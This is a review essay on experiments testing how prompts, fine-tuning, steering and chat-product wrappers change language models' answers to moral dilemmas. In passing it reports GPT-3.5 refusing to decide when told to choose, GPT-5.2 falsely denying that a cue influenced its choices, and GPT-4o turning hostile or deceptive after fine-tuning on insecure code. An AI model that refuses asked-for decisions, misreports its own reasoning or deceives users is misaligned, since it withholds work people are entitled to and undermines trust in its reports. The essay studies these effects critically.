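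The two groups started with similar scores. Right after the conversations, users of the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than the other group, and users of the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on U. Both differences are large by the usual standards of psychology. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the principles. That conclusion may be too strong, because the final test reused the dilemmas participants had discussed, and some may have remembered the answers they had settled on.

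The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, users of the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on D and 0.75 lower on U. Users of the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on U, with no significant change in D. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. A statistical analysis linked the rise in D to lower agreement with ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for any of them, but found no such effect for the rise in U.

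A claim such as "GPT-4o makes its users more utilitarian" would be true of only one of these chatbots. Neither experiment included GPT-4o without moral instructions, so they don't show whether, or in which direction, the default assistant would influence people.

### Guidance that changes one model and not another

In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested whether lawmakers could use instructions to bring a model's advice into line with the law. They put 41 dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini through the API and collected 65,575 decisions. Some prompts contained no moral guidance, and the rest each contained one of three principles. The first, modelled on German constitutional law, treated human dignity as absolute and declared the number of lives saved irrelevant. The second allowed dignity to be balanced against other considerations. The third called for saving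 as many lives as possible.

| Model and measure | No guidance | Absolute dignity | Balanced dignity | Most lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: refused to decide | 24% | 69% | 80% | 5% |
| GPT-4: chose the sacrifice | 79% | 70% | 89% | 87% |
| o3-mini: chose the sacrifice | 76% | 13% | 73% | 82% |

When the prompt mentioned dignity, GPT-3.5 mostly made no choice, although the prompt demanded one. When the prompt presented dignity as absolute, GPT-4 still chose the sacrifice in most cases, while o3-mini largely stopped doing so. Engel and colleagues also criticize o3-mini because the balancing instruction hardly changed its answers. That criticism is weaker, since someone who weighs one person's dignity against five lives may well choose to save the five.

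The results differ greatly between dilemmas, which the averages do not show. On the switch case, GPT-4 chose the sacrifice every time, whatever the instruction. On the footbridge case, it chose to push in 80% of replies when told to save the most lives and in none when given the absolute-dignity instruction. The dignity instruction therefore did affect GPT-4, so its answers on the switch case need another explanation.

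GPT-4's choice to pull the switch is hard to defend as a subtle application of the instruction. The instruction condemned treating a person as a mere means, and according to the doctrine of double effect, pulling the switch does not do that. But the instruction also ruled out considering how many people would be saved, and without that consideration there is no reason to pull the switch. The defence is harder still in a third case, where a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for organs. GPT-4 chose to do so every time under absolute dignity.

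The wording may partly explain the surgeon result. Engel and colleagues adapted dilemmas that had no lever by adding a sentence such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients," so GPT-4 may have treated the case as another switch problem.

GPT-3.5 was similarly uneven, but in the opposite direction. When instructed to save as many lives as possible, it pulled the lever in 99.5% of replies but never pushed the man off the bridge. A researcher who tested only the lever case would have concluded that the instruction made GPT-3.5 reliably utilitarian.

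### Ten framings of one system prompt

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of moral outlooks. The system prompt described the model as an ethics expert and, in nine of its ten versions, named an outlook to guide it. The researchers tested 14 models and model variants on 27 scenarios from the online game *Absurd Trolley Problems*, collecting one reply for each combination of model, scenario and prompt version. Each reply contained a "yes" or "no" to pulling the lever, followed by an explanation, and the researchers flagged explanations that contradicted the answer.

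| Framing | "Yes" | Answer contradicts explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| No outlook named | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

The deontological framing lowered the "yes" rate by only 3 points, but this average is a poor measure of whether models followed the framing, because a "yes" in this game often sacrifices nobody. In some scenarios, pulling the lever saves five people and sacrifices only the *Mona Lisa* or your life savings, and few deontologists would object to that. Individual scenarios are more informative. When the choice was between a best friend and five strangers, 81% of replies saved the friend under the family loyalty framing, compared with 13% under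 the fairness framing.

Each framing had 378 replies, so the 14% contradiction rate for deontology is about 53 replies, against about 19 for utilitarianism. Ding and colleagues report that explanations often cited a rule against harming innocents while the answer followed from the consequences. The reply format may have contributed by putting the answer before the explanation. An instruction might then shape the language of the explanation while the answer stays close to the model's default. Anyone who validates a "deontological" chatbot should compare its verdicts with those the model gives without the instruction, since an explanation that cites duties and rights is weak evidence that the instruction changed the decision.

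### The system prompt and the user's message

An instruction's effect can also depend on who appears to have written it. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models the same fact about a user in two ways. For example, either the system prompt stated that the model was talking to a Christian, or the user's message began "I am a Christian." The models then described 50 social groups, and a program scored each description for negative sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1.

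For each kind of user, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negatively described groups. For five of the six models, the average gap was wider when the system prompt described the user than when the user's own message did, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o. The placement made practically no difference for GPT-4o-mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude described centrists as helping to "maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When the user's message did so, Claude described centrists neutrally.

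A second experiment, closer to moral dilemmas, had the models rank four candidates for a scarce resource in each of 40 scenarios. The rankings again differed between the two conditions. In an organ transplant case, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients depending on where the prompt mentioned that the user was Black. When the system prompt mentioned it, the model also wrote its answer in an imitation of Black American speech.

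But the title claims more than this design can support. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message had no such instruction. That extra sentence could explain much of the difference, including the imitated speech. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers needed to use identical wording in both places.

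The results still matter for anyone trying to reproduce a chat product. A researcher who cannot edit the product's system prompt might paste a suspected instruction into the chat and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the same instruction could still have an effect in the system prompt, where instructions typically have more influence on the model.

### Several copies of one model

Having several copies of a model discuss a case can change their verdict, even if the developer recommends no moral view. Keshmirian and colleagues had six models rate the acceptability of harmful acts from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for up to six rounds and tried to agree, and then each copy gave a private final rating.

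The groups rated the harmful acts as more acceptable only in personal dilemmas, such as pushing somebody off a bridge, where the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80% across all models. The odds rose about fivefold for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. GPT-4.1 changed less, and only its groups of three showed a reliable effect. Discussion made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas such as the switch case.

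These experiments do not isolate the effect of discussion, because the group prompts also asked for a shared judgment and the discussions produced much more text than a single reply. A single copy that reconsidered its answer six times might have shifted just as far. It is also unclear whether "utilitarian" is the right word for the shift. According to the paper's text, groups scored higher on impartial beneficence, the concern for everyone's good that Kahane and colleagues distinguish from willingness to harm. But the paper's table shows lower impartial beneficence for five of the six models, so one of them must be wrong or use a reversed scale.

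Even so, a company could build an "ethics panel" from copies of one model and get verdicts that the model seldom gives alone. The instructions for the discussion matter too. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that in debates between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, 9.4% of verdicts changed under the original system prompt, 6.2% under a "balanced" version and 18.4% under an "adversarial" one.

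### What obedience and resistance reveal

If changing only the instructions turns a "yes" into a "no", the wrapper can reverse the answer by itself. o3-mini never pulled the lever under the absolute dignity instructions, and nearly always pulled it under the others. One such result is enough to show that o3-mini is not utilitarian about the switch in every wrapper. It does not show that the wrapper explains another product's answers, because the same "no" could come from different weights with no instructions at all.

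Resistance is informative in a different way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, propose a simple way to separate the contributions of a model and of a persona assigned by the prompt:

P(action | persona, history) ∝ q(action | persona, history) × w(action | model, history)

Here q is how strongly the persona calls for an action, and w is the model's own tendency to produce it. The same formula can describe moral instructions. Suppose a deontological instruction favours "no" by 50 to 1, while model A's own tendency favours "yes" by 10 to 1 and model B's by 1,000 to 1. Without the instruction, A answers "yes" 91% of the time and B 99.9%, so they look similar. With it, the odds of "yes" fall to 10 to 50 for A and 1,000 to 50 for B, so A answers "yes" 17% of the time and B 95%.

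An opposing instruction can therefore reveal differences in strength between defaults that all look close to 100% through the bare API. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the latent model described earlier.

A researcher still has to rule out that model B is simply bad at following instructions, and testing the same instruction on several dilemmas helps. GPT-4 gave no utilitarian answers on the footbridge dilemma under the absolute dignity instruction, so its unchanged answers on the switch dilemma probably reflect a strong default there. This isn't certain, because the instruction may be more forceful when the case involves pushing someone.

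Different models can also respond to the same words in opposite directions, which the formula doesn't predict if an instruction has the same pull on every model. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old people. They compared the answers to a neutral prompt with the answers when a cue favoured one group and when a matching cue favoured the other. The cues included an alleged survey result, a plea from the user, and an instruction to play a member of the favoured group.

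On average, a cue changed the choice rate by 15 percentage points, but 17.7% of the statistically significant changes went in the opposite direction from the cue. These reversals made up 75% of the significant changes for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, while DeepSeek V3.2 had hardly any. In 44% of the conditions where a model showed no detectable preference under the neutral prompt, it was still much easier to push toward one group than the other.

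Asking the model whether a cue influenced it does not replace this kind of test. In 83% of GPT-5.2's backfires on this task, the model correctly identified the cue when researchers asked afterward, but denied that it had affected the choice. Comparing the model's choices with and without the cue showed that it had.

When several models receive the same instructions and respond differently, the instructions can't explain the difference. The weights are the most likely source, although hidden filters in the companies' APIs may also differ. Researchers can be much more confident that the weights are responsible when they test open models, which they can run on their own computers with a known wrapper.

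Steerability is also separate from the stability of repeated answers. In their role-play experiment, Costa and colleagues also measured "moral susceptibility", which is how much a model's average ratings typically vary from one character to another. The most susceptible of their 15 models scored only 1.6 times as high as the least susceptible, whereas stability varied about 33-fold. The two measures were practically uncorrelated. A model that always gives the same answer when playing one character may therefore change its answer as much as other models do when the character changes.

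Differences between the companies' model families accounted for about 96% of the variation in stability (on a logarithmic scale), and Costa and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training determines stability. Susceptibility showed no clear pattern by family, so they attribute it mainly to earlier training. This second inference is weak, because family still accounted for about half the variation in susceptibility, and a study of 15 models could easily have missed a real pattern.

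### Playing a part

A natural objection is that a model with utilitarian instructions is only playing a part. An actor can play Bentham without adopting his philosophy, and we may likewise learn little about GPT-4o from the utilitarian chatbot's answers.

The objection is correct about the model's default behavior. The chatbot's "yes" is evidence that GPT-4o can produce utilitarian answers, but not that it would do so without the instructions. For claims about the product, it doesn't matter whether the model is playing a part, because the people who talked to the two chatbots still ended up with different moral judgments.

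How a model plays a role can also reveal something about the model itself. GPT-3.5 had clear instructions to save as many lives as possible. A simple utilitarian would have pushed the man off the bridge, but the model never did. Something in its training apparently overrode the instructions, either a moral default or a rule about what an assistant may recommend.

Zhang and colleagues tested this influence more systematically in fiction. They stopped 40 stories partway through, gave the characters detailed personas, and had one of six models play the main characters from there. At 3,846 decision points, they compared what a character did with what the model produced without the persona but with the same name, location and factual memories. Another model sorted the actions into five levels of forcefulness, with giving way at the bottom and violence, threats or deception at the top.

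At about three-quarters of the decision points, the model without the persona already made a choice that the persona would accept. The persona demonstrably changed how forcefully the model acted at fewer than one in five. When the model's choice differed from what the persona would have done, the model was usually more cautious, and at about one point in six it held back where the persona would have acted more forcefully. Interviews with the characters during the stories confirmed that they had not forgotten who they were. So a character that seems true to its persona may mostly be doing what the model would have done anyway.

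The experiment probably understates the personas' influence, because it counts two different actions as the same if they are equally forceful. The version without a persona was also given the story up to that point, including what the character had done under the persona, and could have continued in the same manner. When a persona called for crossing a line, five of the six models had their characters do so about four times in five.

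Other evidence suggests that a role assigned by instructions can be fairly shallow. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B readily introduced itself as a human researcher when the prompt gave it that role, but still said it was a large language model when asked directly. After the researchers shifted its internal activity away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model. In a moral version of this test, a researcher would give a model utilitarian instructions and a dilemma, then ask it separately which view it would take without the instructions. The model's answer could be wrong, as GPT-5.2's denials show, so the researcher would also need to remove the instructions and present the dilemma again.

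The objection is also weaker if the ordinary assistant is itself a character, as Shanahan and colleagues and Marks and colleagues suggest. The default answers would then also come from a role, though the model returns to that role with every request and plays the utilitarian only when instructed to.

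## Experiments that change the model by training or steering

Varying the instructions shows which answers a model can give. To study how training determines the answers it gives without instructions, a researcher has to hold the prompt fixed and change the model, for example by comparing versions that differ in their training.

### A preference for inaction and a preference for "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies. In the first, four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen set cost–benefit reasoning against a moral rule (for example, whether to allow a medically assisted suicide), and the other nine set self-interest against the common good (for example, whether to save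 water during a drought).

The models were more altruistic than the people mainly when altruism meant carrying on as before. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time in that case, but about half the time when it meant acting. People chose it about half the time in both cases. Dolan reported in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025) that the models also endorsed inaction more often than people did in the moral dilemmas, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. A model may therefore be labeled deontological in trolley cases only because it prefers inaction.

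The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate needs help. Someone who prefers to carry on as before would answer "no" to "Do you leave the call to help?" and "yes" to "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" Most models leaned toward "no" on both kinds of question, so their decision changed with the wording. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the exception. The third study found both biases again in everyday quarrels adapted from Reddit. The gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points among its 491 human participants and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points among the models.

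A 30-point gap is enough to change a model's label. A model with no leaning for or against the sacrifice would endorse it 35% of the time if that meant saying "yes", and 65% of the time if it meant saying "no".

The tendency to say "no" has since turned out to have several causes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models, varying whether the question asked if they approved or opposed, and whether "yes" or "no" appeared first. Let d be the change in how often a model endorses the cost–benefit option when "yes" rather than "no" stands for it. Then:

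effect of the word = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

effect of the position = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning endorsed the same option 91 percentage points less often when it had to say "yes" (d = −0.91). The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, although some of the data behind these estimates were incomplete. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, the model showed no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed.

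GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. With neutral letters, it had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question asked, whether that was approval or opposition, even though its d of −0.08 looked fine. Cheung and colleagues' finding about "no" therefore can't be assumed to hold for a current model until that model is tested.

### Where the biases come from

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human choices from psychology experiments. Only the chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model for chatbot use had "induced the biases".

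The comparison between the base model and the chat version is good evidence that their differences arose after pretraining, which they share. But post-training includes example conversations, training on people's ratings, safety training and a special chat format, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Maier suspects the ratings. Testing that would require two versions that differ only in the training on ratings, such as checkpoints saved just before and just after that stage.

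Centaur shows that fine-tuning does not always produce the biases. But it is a weaker control than it seems, because it was fine-tuned on human choices, and people have little or no yes–no bias. That fine-tuning may have trained Centaur not to have one.

The base model may also show no preference for inaction or for "no" because it picks its answers almost at random, since base models often fail to treat a dilemma as a question. Ruling this out requires evidence that the base model chooses sensibly when one option is plainly better. Finally, all three versions belong to one model family, so applying the result to GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 is an extrapolation.

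A better-controlled experiment points partly the other way. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both its own instruction data and the other's. They repeated every run with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data, and the researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases.

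Both results can be right, since pretraining may determine which biases a model can have and fine-tuning may bring them out. One of the 32 biases was the tendency to let a conclusion's believability affect whether an argument seems valid. On valid arguments, both base models scored near zero, but after their original fine-tuning T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. A study of either model alone would have traced the bias to fine-tuning. The experiment used only instruction data, not people's ratings, so it doesn't test Maier's suspicion.

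Model size also seems to matter. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 pairs of scenarios in which inaction leads to opposite results. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down an injured deer. In the first version he waits for your word, and in the second he will do it unless you stop him. The 8-billion-parameter chat model of Llama 3.1 refused to intervene in both versions of a pair 49% of the time, compared with 11% for the 70-billion-parameter one. If chat training causes this bias toward inaction, the size of its effect varies greatly between models in the same family.

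Those rates are hard to compare with Cheung and colleagues' results. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which moral theories conflict, and these exposed the bias more than twice as often as the scenarios they left out. Inaction also meant answering "no" in both versions of each pair, so the score combines a preference for inaction with a preference for the word "no". Cheung and colleagues separated these two preferences.

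### Training a model on one moral theory

Researchers who compare finished models have to guess which part of the training mattered. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, avoided this by doing the training themselves. They started from the 680 ambiguous scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, choosing one of two actions each time. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian choice was to kill him, and the choice under the other two theories was to spare him. An and Du kept the 171 scenarios where the theories led to different choices, used 119 for training and held back 50 for the test.

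Their model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model. It first learned to write out its reasoning before deciding, from examples drawn equally from the three theories. An and Du then ran reinforcement learning three times from the same starting point, once per theory. At each step the model wrote four replies to a scenario, and a program scored them:

- 3 points if the chosen action matched the theory, −1 if it did not, and −3 if the choice was unclear
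- 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in the reasoning, up to a maximum of 2

A reply with the right action earned 3 points with no keywords and 4.5 with five. A reply with the wrong action earned only 1 point even with every keyword, so keywords could not make up for choosing the wrong action. The training method, group relative policy optimization, makes a reply more probable if it scores above its group's average and less probable if it scores below.

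For the test, An and Du removed all references to the theories from the prompt. In the system prompt, they only told the model to consider the situation carefully and choose the most appropriate action. Every version of the model received the same text, so any consistent difference between their answers had to come from the weights.

| Version of the model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
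|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian choices | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological choices | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on virtue ethics never raised the virtue score above its starting value. An and Du think this is because the model already leaned toward virtue ethics.

An and Du calculated how often the model's choices matched each theory, then put the three rates through a softmax, which exaggerates differences when its temperature is low. A score of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the model's verdicts were utilitarian. The gap between 0.964 and 0.014 would mean a difference of about 85 percentage points in the matching rates at a softmax temperature of 0.2, but only about 42 points at 0.1.

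The deontological score also probably overstates how well the method works. An and Du report each model's best score during training, measured on the 50 test scenarios themselves. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse, so someone choosing when to stop training without seeing the test results would probably have gotten a lower score. The utilitarian model's score is more trustworthy because that model did best at the end of training.

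The order of the options could explain some of the gain. Across the dataset, the first of the two actions matched the deontological choice in 74.7% of scenarios and the utilitarian choice in 58.5%, so when the two theories disagree, the utilitarian choice is more often the second action. Unless An and Du shuffled the options, a model could have raised its utilitarian score by learning to prefer option B, much as Llama 2 did in Oh and Demberg's experiment.

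Even with these caveats, An and Du's experiment changed the model itself, which no experiment on instructions can do. Lyu and colleagues made GPT-4o utilitarian with a system prompt, so deleting the prompt would restore the default. An and Du's Qwen is utilitarian without such a prompt, and another company that copied its weights would also get the leaning. It is unknown how well that leaning would withstand different wording or an opposing system prompt, because the test used only one template.

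### Steering a model from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's answers without training it or giving it new instructions. While a model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In activation steering, a researcher finds a pattern in these numbers that goes with some trait, then strengthens or weakens it while the model writes. The weights stay the same, so a company that steered its chat product would be adding to the wrapper, and users could not see the addition. Steering is useful to researchers because it tests whether something inside the model controls an answer.

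In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried steering three small open chat models. They first looked for attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) whose activity predicted the correct answers to a large set of exercises on deontology and utilitarianism. They then looked for units further along in the same layer whose weights pointed toward the word "utilitarianism" or the word "deontology". In some layers, which they call branch points, the same heads fed both groups of units. To make a model more utilitarian, they reduced the signal from these shared heads to the units specific to deontology and changed nothing else.

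They tested the result on 495 everyday quarrels from Reddit. The table gives the percentage of usable replies that cited utilitarianism rather than deontology.

| Model | No steering | Toward utilitarianism | Toward deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 84% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | 82% | 60% | 14% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 59% | 91% | 14% |

Five of the six shifts are large and in the intended direction. The sixth failed, because steering Vicuna toward utilitarianism made it cite utilitarianism less. Yuan and colleagues describe this only as a milder response.

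A second method sets the balance more finely. For each branch point, Yuan and colleagues extracted one direction for each theory and took the difference between them, a = (deontological direction) − (utilitarian direction). If h is the layer's activity and the user wants weights of α_D and α_U on the two theories, the new activity is:

h′ = h + a × (log(α_D / α_U) / k − a·h) / |a|²

Here k is a scaling constant. The product a·h measures how far the activity already leans toward deontology, and the formula makes the smallest change that replaces this lean with the requested one. When the weights are equal, the logarithm is zero, so the formula removes any existing lean. This method kept Llama's balance within five points of the target at every setting. When the prompt asked for the same balance instead, the result often missed the target by 20 points or more.

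Yuan and colleagues counted a reply as utilitarian if it named utilitarianism and not deontology, and their finer measure was whether "utilitarian" or "deontological" was about to follow "From a". They did not count whether the reply blamed the narrator or endorsed the act. A model could switch from "from a utilitarian perspective, you were wrong" to "from a deontological perspective, you were wrong" and be counted as fully converted without changing its verdict. This is a serious concern because the method used those same words to find the relevant units. Ding and colleagues had already found models citing duties while deciding by consequences.

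A small hackathon project used a tool from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to steer two 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, while they rated moral statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and a longer benchmark based on it. Without steering, both models mostly rejected instrumental harm, averaging between 2 and 3 on a seven-point scale where people average about 4. The team then turned internal features labeled, for example, "fairness" and "empathy" up or down. Steering changed Llama 3.3's ratings less than Llama 3.1's, and it changed Llama 3.3's ratings of instrumental harm less than its ratings of impartial beneficence.

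This apparently firm aversion to harming people depended partly on how the statements were worded. When the team inverted them, so that agreeing with one meant accepting many deaths rather than harming one person, many of Llama 3.3's answers implied a greater acceptance of harm and became easier to steer. The features' labels were also a poor guide to their effects. One "fairness" feature could change the ratings a lot, while another hardly changed them.

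Neither experiment found an internal direction that shifts verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas across many unrelated wordings, so whether a single moral tendency underlies these verdicts remains open. Yuan and colleagues show that the models represent the difference between the two theories, and that this representation affects which theory the models invoke. But any model trained on philosophy textbooks needs some such representation to tell the theories apart, even if it favors neither. The Goodfire results are consistent with a response to harm that depends on several features and on how the question presents the harm.

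### Values that developers write down

The companies behind the main chat products write a long document about how the model should behave and train the model toward it, rather than training it to be a utilitarian or a Kantian. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and published a much-expanded version in January 2026. It relies more on judgment than on rules, apart from a short list of things that Claude must never do, and it does not commit Claude to any one ethical theory. Anthropic uses the text in training, for instance to generate examples for Claude to learn from. OpenAI has published and revised its Model Spec since 2024. It sets out a chain of command for conflicting instructions, along with default behaviors that customers and users may change.

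These documents are useful evidence of what a company intended. If a constitution calls for even-handedness on contested questions and the model gives a balanced non-answer to the footbridge case, post-training is a more plausible source of the non-answer. But the documents are poor evidence of what the weights contain. OpenAI has acknowledged that its production models don't fully follow the Model Spec. A company can also repeat the same values in a product's system prompt, and then the product's behavior won't show whether the training worked.

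An obvious check is to take the system prompt away. Huang sent more than 1.3 million separate requests with no system prompt, except for one line about formatting for the two Gemini models. Part of the experiment avoided yes-or-no questions and asked the models to rate how acceptable each of the two courses of action was. A model's stance on a dilemma was the difference between the ratings:

stance = acceptability of the cost–benefit option − acceptability of following the rule

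The result runs from −1 to 1. Huang asked for the ratings in 24 ways, changing the scale, its direction and the wording. The typical spread between equivalent versions was about 0.14, small compared with the differences between dilemmas, which covered nearly the whole range. Claude Opus 5's stances moved by only 0.06 on average when it reasoned at maximum length. Gemini 3 Flash consistently ranked the dilemmas differently from the other models. When models explained in their own words what they would do, they took a side in 97.5% of replies, and their choices mostly agreed with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

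This is some of the best evidence so far that current models have stable moral defaults even without a system prompt or a character to play. Each request was independent, so the models could not have used earlier answers to stay consistent. However, the dilemmas were well known and may have been in the training data. Huang also didn't compare the stances with a constitution or with the same models' answers under a product's system prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether these defaults match the character the company described.

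### When a customer trains a copy

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a fine-tuned copy is a different model from the original. Suppose a hospital software firm fine-tunes a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on its own triage records, and the copy then recommends taking a ventilator from one patient to save two others. A newspaper would be wrong to report that GPT-4o recommended this, even if the firm still advertises that its product uses GPT-4o.

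Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method, changes the model and not just the wrapper, even though many customers' copies made this way leave the original weights untouched. LoRA trains a small set of extra numbers and stores them separately, but the software adds their effect to that of the weights at every step of the computation. The model therefore computes a different function and would give different answers to the same input, whereas a system prompt changes only the input.

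A better objection is that the copy inherits nearly everything from the original. Itzhak and colleagues support this with their finding that biases followed the base model more than the fine-tuning data. It is a reasonable guess that a lightly tuned copy of GPT-4o still rejects the push in the footbridge case, but somebody would have to put the case to both models in the same wrapper to check. If both reject the push at the same rate, the copy probably inherited the tendency, but the evidence that GPT-4o has it would still come from testing GPT-4o itself.

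The guess can easily be wrong because it takes so little training to change a model's behavior. An and Du did it with 119 scenarios. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) also found that fine-tuning on small datasets shifted models' behavior, and tested the resulting models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. The training doesn't have to mention morality. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o hostile or deceptive on unrelated questions contained no dilemmas, so a customer who fine-tunes a model for programming could change its moral answers without meaning to.

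## Audits and incidents in deployed chat products

Nearly all the experiments so far ran through an API or on a model the researchers controlled, so they could change one thing and hold the rest fixed. In a chat product, an outsider controls little more than the question. But an auditor can send the same question to the product and to the API. If the answers differ, the API result is a poor guide to the answers the public gets.

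In an early case from 2024, a Proof News reporter asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, Claude replied that there were reasonable arguments on multiple sides, but the chatbot firmly rejected the idea. The reporter then tried a sample dilemma that Anthropic gave developers, in which an official offers a journalist a bribe to bury a story about corruption. The API model at first declined to advise on the bribe, and a newer version advised against taking it. The chatbot condemned the bribe but suggested offering the official a chance to resign quietly before publication, which the reporter thought might amount to blackmail.

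The story gives only a reply or two per question, so chance may explain some of the differences. Still, Anthropic and Meta had told the newsroom that their chatbots' election safeguards did not extend to their APIs, which is direct evidence that companies put different wrappers around their models in chatbots and APIs.

### The same questions at the same moment

From March to May 2026, Wang and colleagues audited seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Six measured general abilities such as school mathematics, and the other three measured social bias, specialist knowledge, and the tendency to side with whoever describes a quarrel.

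For each question, the researchers' software opened a new chat or API request for every system, waited until all were ready, and submitted the question to all of them within seconds. An update during the study would therefore not create a gap between a company's chat product and its API unless the company had updated only one of them. The software typed each question into the chat box because one site turned long pasted questions into file attachments. The researchers switched off memory, chat history and tools. They couldn't switch off Gemini's web search, so they told Gemini not to search in either the chat product or the API. They asked each question five times.

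On average, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat products (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven did worse overall in the chat product, although GPT 5.3 Instant did better there on the bias test and on one test of common sense. Repeated answers agreed 94.8% of the time in the chat products, compared with 96.9% through the API.

GPT 5.4 Thinking scored about 5 points lower in ChatGPT than through the API. For comparison, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 without extended reasoning differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark through the API. The largest drop for GPT 5.4 Thinking, 19 points, was on a test of working out what a sentence refers to, so the gap isn't limited to topics where a company might want its product to be cautious.

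API results also did not reliably predict which system would do best. The correlation between the systems' rankings in the two settings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This average understates the agreement because the systems were nearly tied on several benchmarks. The correlation was 0.07 in school mathematics, where all seven systems scored 98% or 99% through the API, and 0.96 on specialist knowledge, where scores ranged widely.

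These results do not establish that the wrapper caused the gap, because Wang and colleagues could match each chat product to an API model only by published name and documentation, and could not confirm that both used the same checkpoint. They also used paid accounts (ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro), and users on free plans might get a different model or settings.

### Siding with the person who asks

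The quarrels from the "Am I the Asshole" forum produced the largest average gap of the nine benchmarks, 11.9 points. The gap averaged about 2.4 points on the other eight. A system fails a pair of stories if it finds the teller not at fault in both versions. The table gives the percentage of pairs each system passed. For the middle column, the researchers added a publicly circulating copy of the product's system prompt to the API request.

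| System | API | API with circulated prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6 | not tested | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 86.6 | not tested | 78.8 |

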